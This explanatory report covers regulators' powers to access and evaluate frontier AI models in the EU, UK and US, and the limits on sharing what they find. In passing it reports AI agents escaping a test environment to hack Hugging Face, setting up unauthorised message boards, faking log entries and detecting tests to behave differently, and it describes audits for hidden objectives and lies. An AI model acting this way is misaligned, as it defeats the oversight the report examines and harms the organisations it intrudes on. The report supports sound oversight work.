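# Regulators' access to frontier AI models and the limits on sharing what they find

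## What access and purpose limits mean, and who holds the powers today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators mostly define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOPs, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOPs, for models deployed in the EU, though the EU's AI Office can grant a waiver. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers these laws cover.

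Users of such a model see its inputs and outputs. The developer also has the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), traces of the model's internal activity, versions without safety guardrails, and the logs of its own tests. Outsiders can read what the developer writes about this material but cannot check it against the material itself.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) got out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 actions from logs of the attack on its own servers.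 But only Anthropic could search its test runs, so an outsider without those logs cannot check its count of three incidents.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that AI developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from the same month, which complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted public officials to be able to check such claims, for instance on computing power and test results.

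### Three powers and three limits

A **request for information** is a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers. It takes little effort and can go to many companies at once, but the reply is the developer's own account, and the regulator has to know what to ask. The Commission first asked the largest companies about their use of outside testers and how they monitor models already on the market. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic narrower questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen explained the follow-up in ECO, saying that the companies had filed incident reports but her officials still lacked an overall view.

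In a **model evaluation**, the regulator, or experts it appoints, tests the model to find out what it does or whether the developer has complied with the law. The regulator can then rely on a measurement instead of the developer's account, but the measurement is only as good as the testers' access to the model. In May 2026 RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, brought together about 40 people from AI companies, testing organisations and policy bodies to discuss this. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants thought tests through a model's ordinary programming interface were becoming less useful, partly because some models can detect a test and behave differently during it. RUSI also found no shared working definition of "access", so a statute that grants access without defining it leaves the main dispute unresolved.

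In an **inspection**, officials enter premises or systems to examine records, equipment or staff practice. They can check whether engineers follow the company's published security rules, or whether the logs match the report the company submitted. Inspection also exposes more unrelated material than other forms of access. An official looking for the record of one test run may find the correspondence of everyone who worked on it.

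The law can restrict all of these powers by limiting what officials may **collect** (for example, only the logs of one model's safety tests), what they may **use** the material for, and who may **receive** it from them.

These limits do not imply one another. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can let the US government examine new models early. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes that access subject to requirements that list "use" and "nondisclosure" separately. It leaves their content to a framework that officials were to design with developers. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not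 tell then what the use requirement was.

Confidentiality limits who information may be disclosed to, while purpose limitation restricts how those who have it may use it. People easily confuse the two. Under purpose limitation, an agency that obtained information for one lawful purpose may not use it for another without a separate legal basis.

Suppose a safety agency demands a developer's test logs to check whether a model can help with cyberattacks. An official notices messages among them which suggest that the company has underpaid its payroll taxes, and she hands them to a tax prosecutor in the same building. The prosecutor keeps the messages in a safe. He uses them only to work out which bank records to demand, and he wins his case on the bank records. No competitor or journalist ever sees a line of the logs. Confidentiality has held perfectly, and the company stands convicted of a tax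 offence because it answered a safety regulator. (Lawyers call the prosecutor's method derivative use: the protected information serves as a lead and never appears in court.)

An agency can also make confidential findings public while staying within its safety purpose, for example by publishing alarming test results to warn hospitals. A drafter who wants both protections therefore has to include both a confidentiality rule and a purpose limit.

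### Why the strength of the power and the fate of the findings belong together

When an investigator must have grounds to suspect a particular offence, those grounds also determine what is relevant. Someone looking for evidence of one fraud has a reason to open some files but not others, and a judge can check afterwards whether the search kept to relevant material.

Suspicionless access is access that a regulator may demand without evidence that the particular company has broken the law. The case for it is strong where only the company holds the evidence. Before Anthropic searched its 140,000 runs, an outsider had little to justify demanding them, so a regulator that needed grounds for suspicion would in practice have had to wait for Anthropic's announcement. The drawback is that there is no suspected offence to determine at the outset which files are relevant. A statute can still narrow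 what officials collect, but safety logs are broad by nature, so much of the protection has to come later, from the rules on use and onward disclosure.

This problem is easy to miss in voluntary schemes, because a developer that dislikes what happens to its information can set conditions or stop supplying it. Under a compulsory power the developer can't refuse, so the statute has to provide the protection that the developer could previously negotiate for itself.

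Developers and civil-liberties lawyers fear a general search, in which officials may look at everything without giving a reason and then share what they find with every other department. Even voluntary schemes arouse some of this suspicion. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, asked whether the government might use the early review under Executive Order 14409 to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that a clause the British government had just proposed would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. The experts at RUSI's meeting had a narrower concern, that outside access could expose trade secrets or give attackers a way in. Good security and a duty of secrecy largely address that concern, but they don't address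 the fear of a general search, because the official who misuses the material is entitled to hold it.

Agencies have the opposite fear, that they will find a danger and have to ignore it. An evaluator testing a model's hacking skill might find that it gives workable help with a pathogen, or that thieves have already copied its weights. A strict enough purpose limit would bar her from telling either the health authorities or the police. Few people would defend that result, and California already has reporting rules for a similar situation. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, which can be the police. These rules don't govern what officials may pass on, but an exception for officials could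 follow the same pattern.

Civil-liberties lawyers sometimes favor disclosing findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security. He said this approach brings secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and he wanted officials to explain their decisions in public. A strict limit on who may receive findings would please many developers but add to the secrecy he objects to.

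### Who can compel what

In May 2026 the European Union had an AI Act and an AI Office to supervise it, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models would not take effect for another three months. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that had set off that spring's debate on cybersecurity, but they had no agreement on access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided saying whether it had formally requested access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly, apart from the technology and security companies Anthropic had selected.

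The Commission could hold as many meetings as it liked, but it could not make a company answer by a certain date or give reasons for a refusal, and it could not choose which model it saw. It also had not decided who would receive the access OpenAI was offering. Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a Commission department as candidates, but gave no specifics on how they would keep the access secure.

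The powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, even just for refusing to answer a request, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Providers of the most capable models got additional questions, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the only steps the Commission had made public were requests, and the open letter in Uuk urged it to go on to evaluations and, where necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The Act may also have a serious gap, because specialists doubt that it covers incidents during tests before a model's release, though a Commission official has argued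 that it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

Britain is in nearly the reverse position. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before release since soon after its foundation in November 2023 and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In May, it had more access through companies' goodwill than Brussels could get. The arrangement looked weaker in September, when the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

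On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The clause that Smith criticised, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would give access a statutory basis. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

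Federal testing in the United States also depends on consent. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A statutory limit on who may receive findings would govern this sort of change.

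Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no public definition of the term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September has no enforcement mechanism. The signatories have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), but those auditors will work for the companies.

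Federal power to compel evidence from AI companies comes from older consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI proposal in Congress, was still under revision on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

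**Powers over frontier developers, December 2026**

| Body or jurisdiction | What it can compel | What rests on consent or is still to come | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for the Commission | Information and model evaluations; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Publicly reported steps so far are requests for information | Stan; Uuk |
| US: FTC | Testimony and documents, in an investigation of unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation open | Baker Botts |
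| US: CAISSI and the NSA-led review | No model access | Voluntary testing; under the order, up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | Associated Press; Federal Register |
| California | Incident reports; summaries, normally quarterly, of risks from large developers' internal use of their models; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The state relies on developers' reports and published safety frameworks | Kodama and Chen |
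| New York | From 1 January 2027, incident reports within 72 hours and duties otherwise close to California's | The law takes effect in 2027 | Kodama and Chen |
| Illinois | See the section on American law | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | No model access | Tests before release, under voluntary agreements | Cavanaugh and Camilleri; The Indian Express |

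## Deciding how much access a check requires

The working rule for a regulator with one of these powers is to request the least access that will answer its question. This protects the developer's secrets and makes limits on use and disclosure easier to keep, because officials can't pass on information they never collected. But too little access is also harmful, because a test too shallow to find a danger produces a reassuring report that the developer can quote.

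A regulator usually needs deeper access to rule out a danger than to confirm it. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove that it can't, since a cleverer prompt or a little extra training might have succeeded.

### What each kind of access can establish

The least burdensome request is for documents and logs, such as safety policies, test reports and records of what a model did. Regulators can use them to establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised, when, and by what method. But documents contain only what the company knew when it wrote them. In July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week after its agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A request for incident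 reports during that week would probably have produced nothing.

Raw logs solve only part of this problem, because agents can falsify them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, led the outside investigation of the breach. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents had faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a regulator can't assume that a log is accurate just because no human has edited it.

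Test reports also list a model's known weaknesses, and logs may hold users' conversations or employees' messages. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data, though they call their ratings indicative. Their study for RUSI, supported by Google, drew on 39 experts. It covers only private evaluators, but someone trying to steal a model's weights would probably be as willing to target a regulator.

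With black-box queries, testers send prompts and read the replies. This suits any question about outputs, such as whether a model scores two groups of job applicants differently. The version they query matters a great deal, because the public product has filters that refuse dangerous requests and a tester may end up measuring the filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore also count the following as black-box access: a version without training to refuse harmful requests, snapshots from earlier in training, the model's raw written reasoning, and a switch that turns the filters off. Even then, testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). The main risks are that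 methods for getting past safeguards leak and that someone trains a copy of the model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation.

Before a language model writes the next word, or piece of a word, it computes a probability for each candidate. A tester who sees these probabilities can learn that a dangerous answer had, say, a 2% chance of appearing, without asking the same question hundreds of times. The tester can't tell from the probabilities alone why the model assigned them. An outsider can also use them to work out engineering secrets about the model's size and architecture.

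Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on data the tester chooses. It shows what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, whether that person stole the model or bought fine-tuning from the developer. It provides little evidence of how often the released model would misbehave, because the tester has changed the model. It also gives the tester a method for removing the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because changes persist and affect everyone who later uses the model. Working on a separate copy, in a closed environment on the developer's servers, removes much of that risk.

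Activations are the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes an input, whereas its weights stay the same from one input to the next. Both can reveal things that never appear in the model's replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both, the game doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. The paper also cites a study in which detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that used its text.

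Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A developer can send testers activations while keeping the weights on its own servers, so a regulator that needs only activations should request those instead of the weights.

Access to training data can show whether a developer removed material it claims to have removed, such as virology papers, and it helps testers choose which dangerous subjects to probe. It can't show what the model learned. It also exposes any personal information in the files and the developer's methods of selecting and cleaning data, which a competitor could copy. To limit this exposure, the regulator can often search the dataset and take away only the number of matches.

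Some models never reach the market. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI says it had not intended for production. A regulator that tested only products on sale would have missed it. To examine internal deployments, a regulator has to ask which models the company runs for itself, with what permissions and tools, and who monitors them. The answers reveal unreleased work and the layout of the company's systems. If officials hold login credentials to those systems, the credentials become a target too. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as high and note that access to computing infrastructure is the hardest to detect and revoke.

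Interviews with staff can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as how a dataset was put together or which rule people ignore. METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, weeks before the period under investigation. One suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain their behaviour. Investigators have to check leads like these against logs or tests. METR's investigators did not check the one about training because it was outside the agreed scope. Interviews are also the hardest kind of access to confine, because an employee who came to explain a test log may well mention something unrelated, such as a pay dispute.

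### Three levels, and the time to use them

Charnock and colleagues sort most of these options into three access levels (AL), each including the one before. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and left out staff interviews.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, including to versions without safeguards; raw reasoning | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; safeguards and how well they perform; brief assertions about internal tests | Minor updates; models that pose low risk |
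| AL2, grey-box | Output probabilities; fine-tuning on the tester's data; the filters' responses | Detailed test methods; settings for tools and data connections | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Activations; gradients (the signals that steer training); direct access to the filters | A detailed breakdown of training data; full internal test reports; rules on staff access | Step changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the result |

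The first two levels come with at least 20 business days of testing and the third with more. Charnock and colleagues take the 20 days from the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. In practice, testing periods have been much shorter. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A regulator given only five days would probably have gained more by negotiating for time than for access to activations.

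Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests on experiments with open models. They worked from public information, and companies may give more access in private.

The levels are useful as vocabulary, but a statute that prescribed them would require too much. A regulator that asked for "AL3" because it needed activations for one test would also receive the training-data breakdown and the staff access rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend choosing items separately.

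### How much deeper access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured what deeper access contributes to an audit. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out the audit, and scored them on cases they had not seen. They varied access to the model, data (the number of queries) and computing power (the size of the probe). Access widened in steps, from the model's final answer to the probabilities or scores behind it, and then to its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. They ran each combination of access, data and computing power 64 times.

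The fairness audit used 1,650 small classifiers, models that give a yes-or-no prediction, each trained on its own synthetic data. The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 4 to 100 queries. A larger probe cut the average error in that estimate by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as would be expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

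Results were very different for manipulation, in which a dishonest developer receives a query and reports the model's answer to some other input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, plausibly because it retains traces of the input that later layers lose. More data helped little after about 100 queries per model.

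A regulator faces the same problem when the developer runs the queries and sends back the replies. A developer willing to fake an answer might also fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues think faking activations would be harder, because those from many layers have to be consistent with each other, but detecting the fakes would take a sophisticated probe and a large sample.

The lie detection tests used four real language models, all open and with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, under a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. Access again mattered most, but nearly all of the gain came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each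 further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. Adding one hidden layer raised the score to 0.98, and even with only 100 transcripts the probes then scored 0.92.

Those figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing its answer under similar pressure, the score was highest with output probabilities and fell as the probe was given access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and full access, it was near chance (0.49 on Llama, 0.47 on Mistral). The extra detail probably let the probe learn the peculiarities of one kind of lie. More access can therefore make an auditor worse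 at detecting unfamiliar lies, so an official who reports that a lie detector found nothing should say which kinds of lie it was trained on.

These numbers are too specific to the experiments to copy into a regulation. Two of the three tasks used toy classifiers with five inputs, and the third used lies from a benchmark. The auditors were neural networks that, unlike people, couldn't change their approach partway through. The researchers also knew the correct answers in advance and used them to train the probes, which a regulator could rarely do. Other methods might get more out of the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what that access allows. The ranking of the three resources within each task is more likely to hold in other settings than the sizes of the gains.

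The two papers partly disagree about whether one kind of access can replace another. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can't, because a backdoor may stay hidden from queries even if the tester has the full dataset. Goyal and colleagues found that it sometimes can. Extra transcripts made up for missing hidden layers on Mistral, though not on average across the four models. In a fairness audit, a regulator that can't get a model's internals could reasonably accept a larger query allowance instead, unless it suspects that the company is manipulating the answers.

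### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how restricted access affects a real inquiry. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added, about which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

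The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs would help. A safety regulator would have wanted answers to all of them. The investigators also couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been sensible security, but it ruled out the obvious experiment of putting the model back in a similar situation. A regulator would need the power to order a company to preserve such a model for supervised tests.

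OpenAI was more generous with data. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the three investigators could read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. A regulator with its own computing budget could use another company's model for this work, if the law let it take the transcripts off-site.

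OpenAI could strike any non-public information from METR's published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR secured the right to say on the first page whether the cuts mattered, and wrote that none was important to its conclusions except those it had marked. Such a statement is useful in any inquiry where the company controls redaction, because readers otherwise cannot judge what is missing.

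METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, beneath *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called its terms extremely restrictive and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. The exercise was unusually open for a voluntary arrangement, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back for more than they had first agreed. Its terms would still be too weak for an official investigation, because the company under investigation could influence the questions and made the final decision on what the public could read.

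### Secure access and its cost in independence

The usual way to give outsiders deep access safely is to have vetted visitors work under escort in on-site rooms, so that the weights and transcripts stay in the building. Other industries routinely use such rooms. But the company still decides when the room is open and what is in it, and visitors can't consult the evidence after they leave. METR's investigators, for example, couldn't confirm which agent had ordered the search for Hugging Face passwords because they were off the premises when they wrote up that episode.

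Another approach leaves the model on the developer's servers and gives testers a special interface that can return probabilities or activations. Hurel and colleagues would add security controls such as logging each session, cancelling credentials automatically and having the developer check queries for suspicious patterns. This check is reasonable for a private tester, but a regulator's queries show what it suspects, so the company could prepare its defence while the test is still running. The regulator could keep the query logs itself and open them to the company only if it had evidence of misuse.

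Secure enclaves may reduce this problem. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer in which a test can run on the model without the tester seeing the weights or, in some designs, the developer seeing the test. The regulator then relies less on the developer's word but still needs the developer's cooperation, because current systems require all parties to be online at the same time. These systems also struggle with very large computations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Enclaves suit tests that the regulator can specify in advance but will frustrate an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

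Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a longer period, with access closer to an employee's. Because they are there every day, they can notice tests that nobody wrote up, and they don't have to learn how the logs work during a crisis. Goyal and colleagues cite an arrangement of this kind with Accenture, a consulting firm, that Anthropic announced in September 2026. They describe a range from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors who have more independence but see less.

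People in that position also come to depend on the company's goodwill. METR took no payment from OpenAI and was there for only six days, yet its investigators acknowledged that their work relies on good relations with developers. They said they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who spends a year in the building, on a contract the company can end, would feel more of this pressure. So would the licensed private verifiers that appear in American legislation, if developers choose and pay them. Officials paid by the regulator would be better placed to resist it, particularly if they rotate between companies and the developer cannot have them removed.

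### Matching the question to the access

The access level listed below for each check is an inference from this evidence, and better test methods could change it. The regulator can start with that level and ask for more if the result is unclear.

| Regulator's question | Least access likely to answer it | Why less falls short | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the safety tests it promised? | Test plans, results and dated logs, with short interviews about how staff produced them | A summary only repeats the claim under review | Known weaknesses of the model; staff messages |
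| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Large numbers of black-box queries to the version on the market | A small sample gives unreliable averages | Little beyond ordinary use |
| Could the model help with a cyberattack or a pathogen if its safeguards failed? | Queries to a version without safeguards, with its raw reasoning and at least 20 business days; fine-tuning before the regulator concludes that it could not | Filters on the public version hide what the model can do | Dangerous answers; ways around safeguards |
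| Do the answers the developer supplies come from the model and the inputs it claims? | Output probabilities and activations, including from the layer nearest the input, for a sample of queries | In the simulated audits, final answers alone did no better than chance | Details of the architecture |
| Why did the company's own agents cause an incident? | Transcripts and system logs that the regulator selects, staff interviews, and supervised tests of the preserved model | A selection made by the company may omit the cause | Unreleased models; internal systems; users' data |

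## Using the European Union's powers step by step

Once an official at the AI Office has worked out what access a check requires, she still has to obtain it lawfully, and in practice she starts by talking to the provider. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. But in March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, a Commission official said that smaller providers had sometimes been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, even the training-data summary that the Act requires.

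### The request for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, sets out the first formal step, a request for information. The Commission may ask for the documentation the Act requires the provider to draw up, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

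The Commission can take any of these steps without suspecting a company of wrongdoing, but it must need the information to assess the company's compliance.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also initiate a request if it needs information for its own work. Under the panel's rules, which SpringLex (2025) reproduces, the AI Office then either prepares a decision for the Commission or gives the panel its reasons for refusing.

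The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. It may do so again before asking for access to a model, to learn about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue is optional, and the Act sets no fine for declining. Its main use is to find out which records exist and what the company calls them, so that the request can name them. Without those details, a request for "all safety evaluations" could produce either a summary or several million files.

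### The first requests, August 2026

Reports disagree on when the Commission first used this power. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives Monday 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August, from an interview with Virkkunen, that the Commission had sent its first requests that week. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv had reported the requests three days earlier. The 24 August date fits the other evidence, but it rests on Mätzler's account rather than a published Commission document.

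The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026). Most concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about it. A separate set on safety went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that she had left others out because her officials were already in close contact with them.

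The safety questions covered outside testing and monitoring after release. They also covered how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, protect the buildings and equipment that house it, and handle outsiders' safety recommendations.

The Commission withheld the recipients' names. Regnier explained that these were "simple requests for information" and would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. By October, the news agency AFP was counting both among the recipients, in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*

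The word "simple" has caused confusion over whether the companies had to reply. In a different part of the Act, which covers certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the AI Office has to tell it so. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows a fine for failing to comply. The August requests concerned the duties of model providers, so on the wording of the Act the companies had to reply, even if a request was labelled "simple".

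It is less clear what would have happened to a company that stayed silent. Euractiv described a two-stage practice, in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company only if that fails too. The Act doesn't require a second letter, but it also doesn't require the first to mention the fine for silence, only the fine for bad answers. A company that ignored a letter headed "simple" could argue that it had misunderstood in good faith, and the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. An official who wants to be able to enforce a request should leave out the word "simple" and state both fines.

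The public knows little about the answers. Regnier said the rules had already made providers hand over information but gave no details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions, but by late November it had announced no evaluation, preliminary findings or fine.

### Deciding to evaluate

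*Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. If the information it obtained by request is insufficient, the office may test the model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate a model in the Act's most capable category to investigate systemic risks at Union level, meaning dangers that affect the EU as a whole.

Neither ground requires suspicion of a breach. If a developer answers every question fully and on time but its documents still don't show whether the model's safeguards work, the information is insufficient and the AI Office can test the model itself. To investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office doesn't need to have sent a request first. The panel can prompt such an investigation with a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, but the AI Office can also act without one, because the Act introduces the alert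 as an example, with the words "in particular".

The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" before it opens a formal investigation of an AI system under Article 75a, but Article 92 contains no comparable wording.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. A provider that has answered fully can dispute that the information was insufficient, so an official should record what is missing and why another request wouldn't supply it. The systemic-risk ground is looser, because almost any serious danger from a frontier model might qualify. Before evaluating on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Board can criticize a weak plan but can't veto it.

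The Commission must also state the purpose and reasons in its request for access. This requirement probably limits an evaluation more than the other conditions do, because the purpose determines how much access the Commission can justify.

### The access decision

The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum connection speeds. Speed matters because a fairness audit can need many queries, and a developer could ruin the audit by answering them slowly.

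The Commission may ask for access to anything from an ordinary programming interface to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while its testers interact with it. It can demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and this list is not exhaustive. This access goes further than the white-box level that Charnock and colleagues describe, which includes activations but not the servers.

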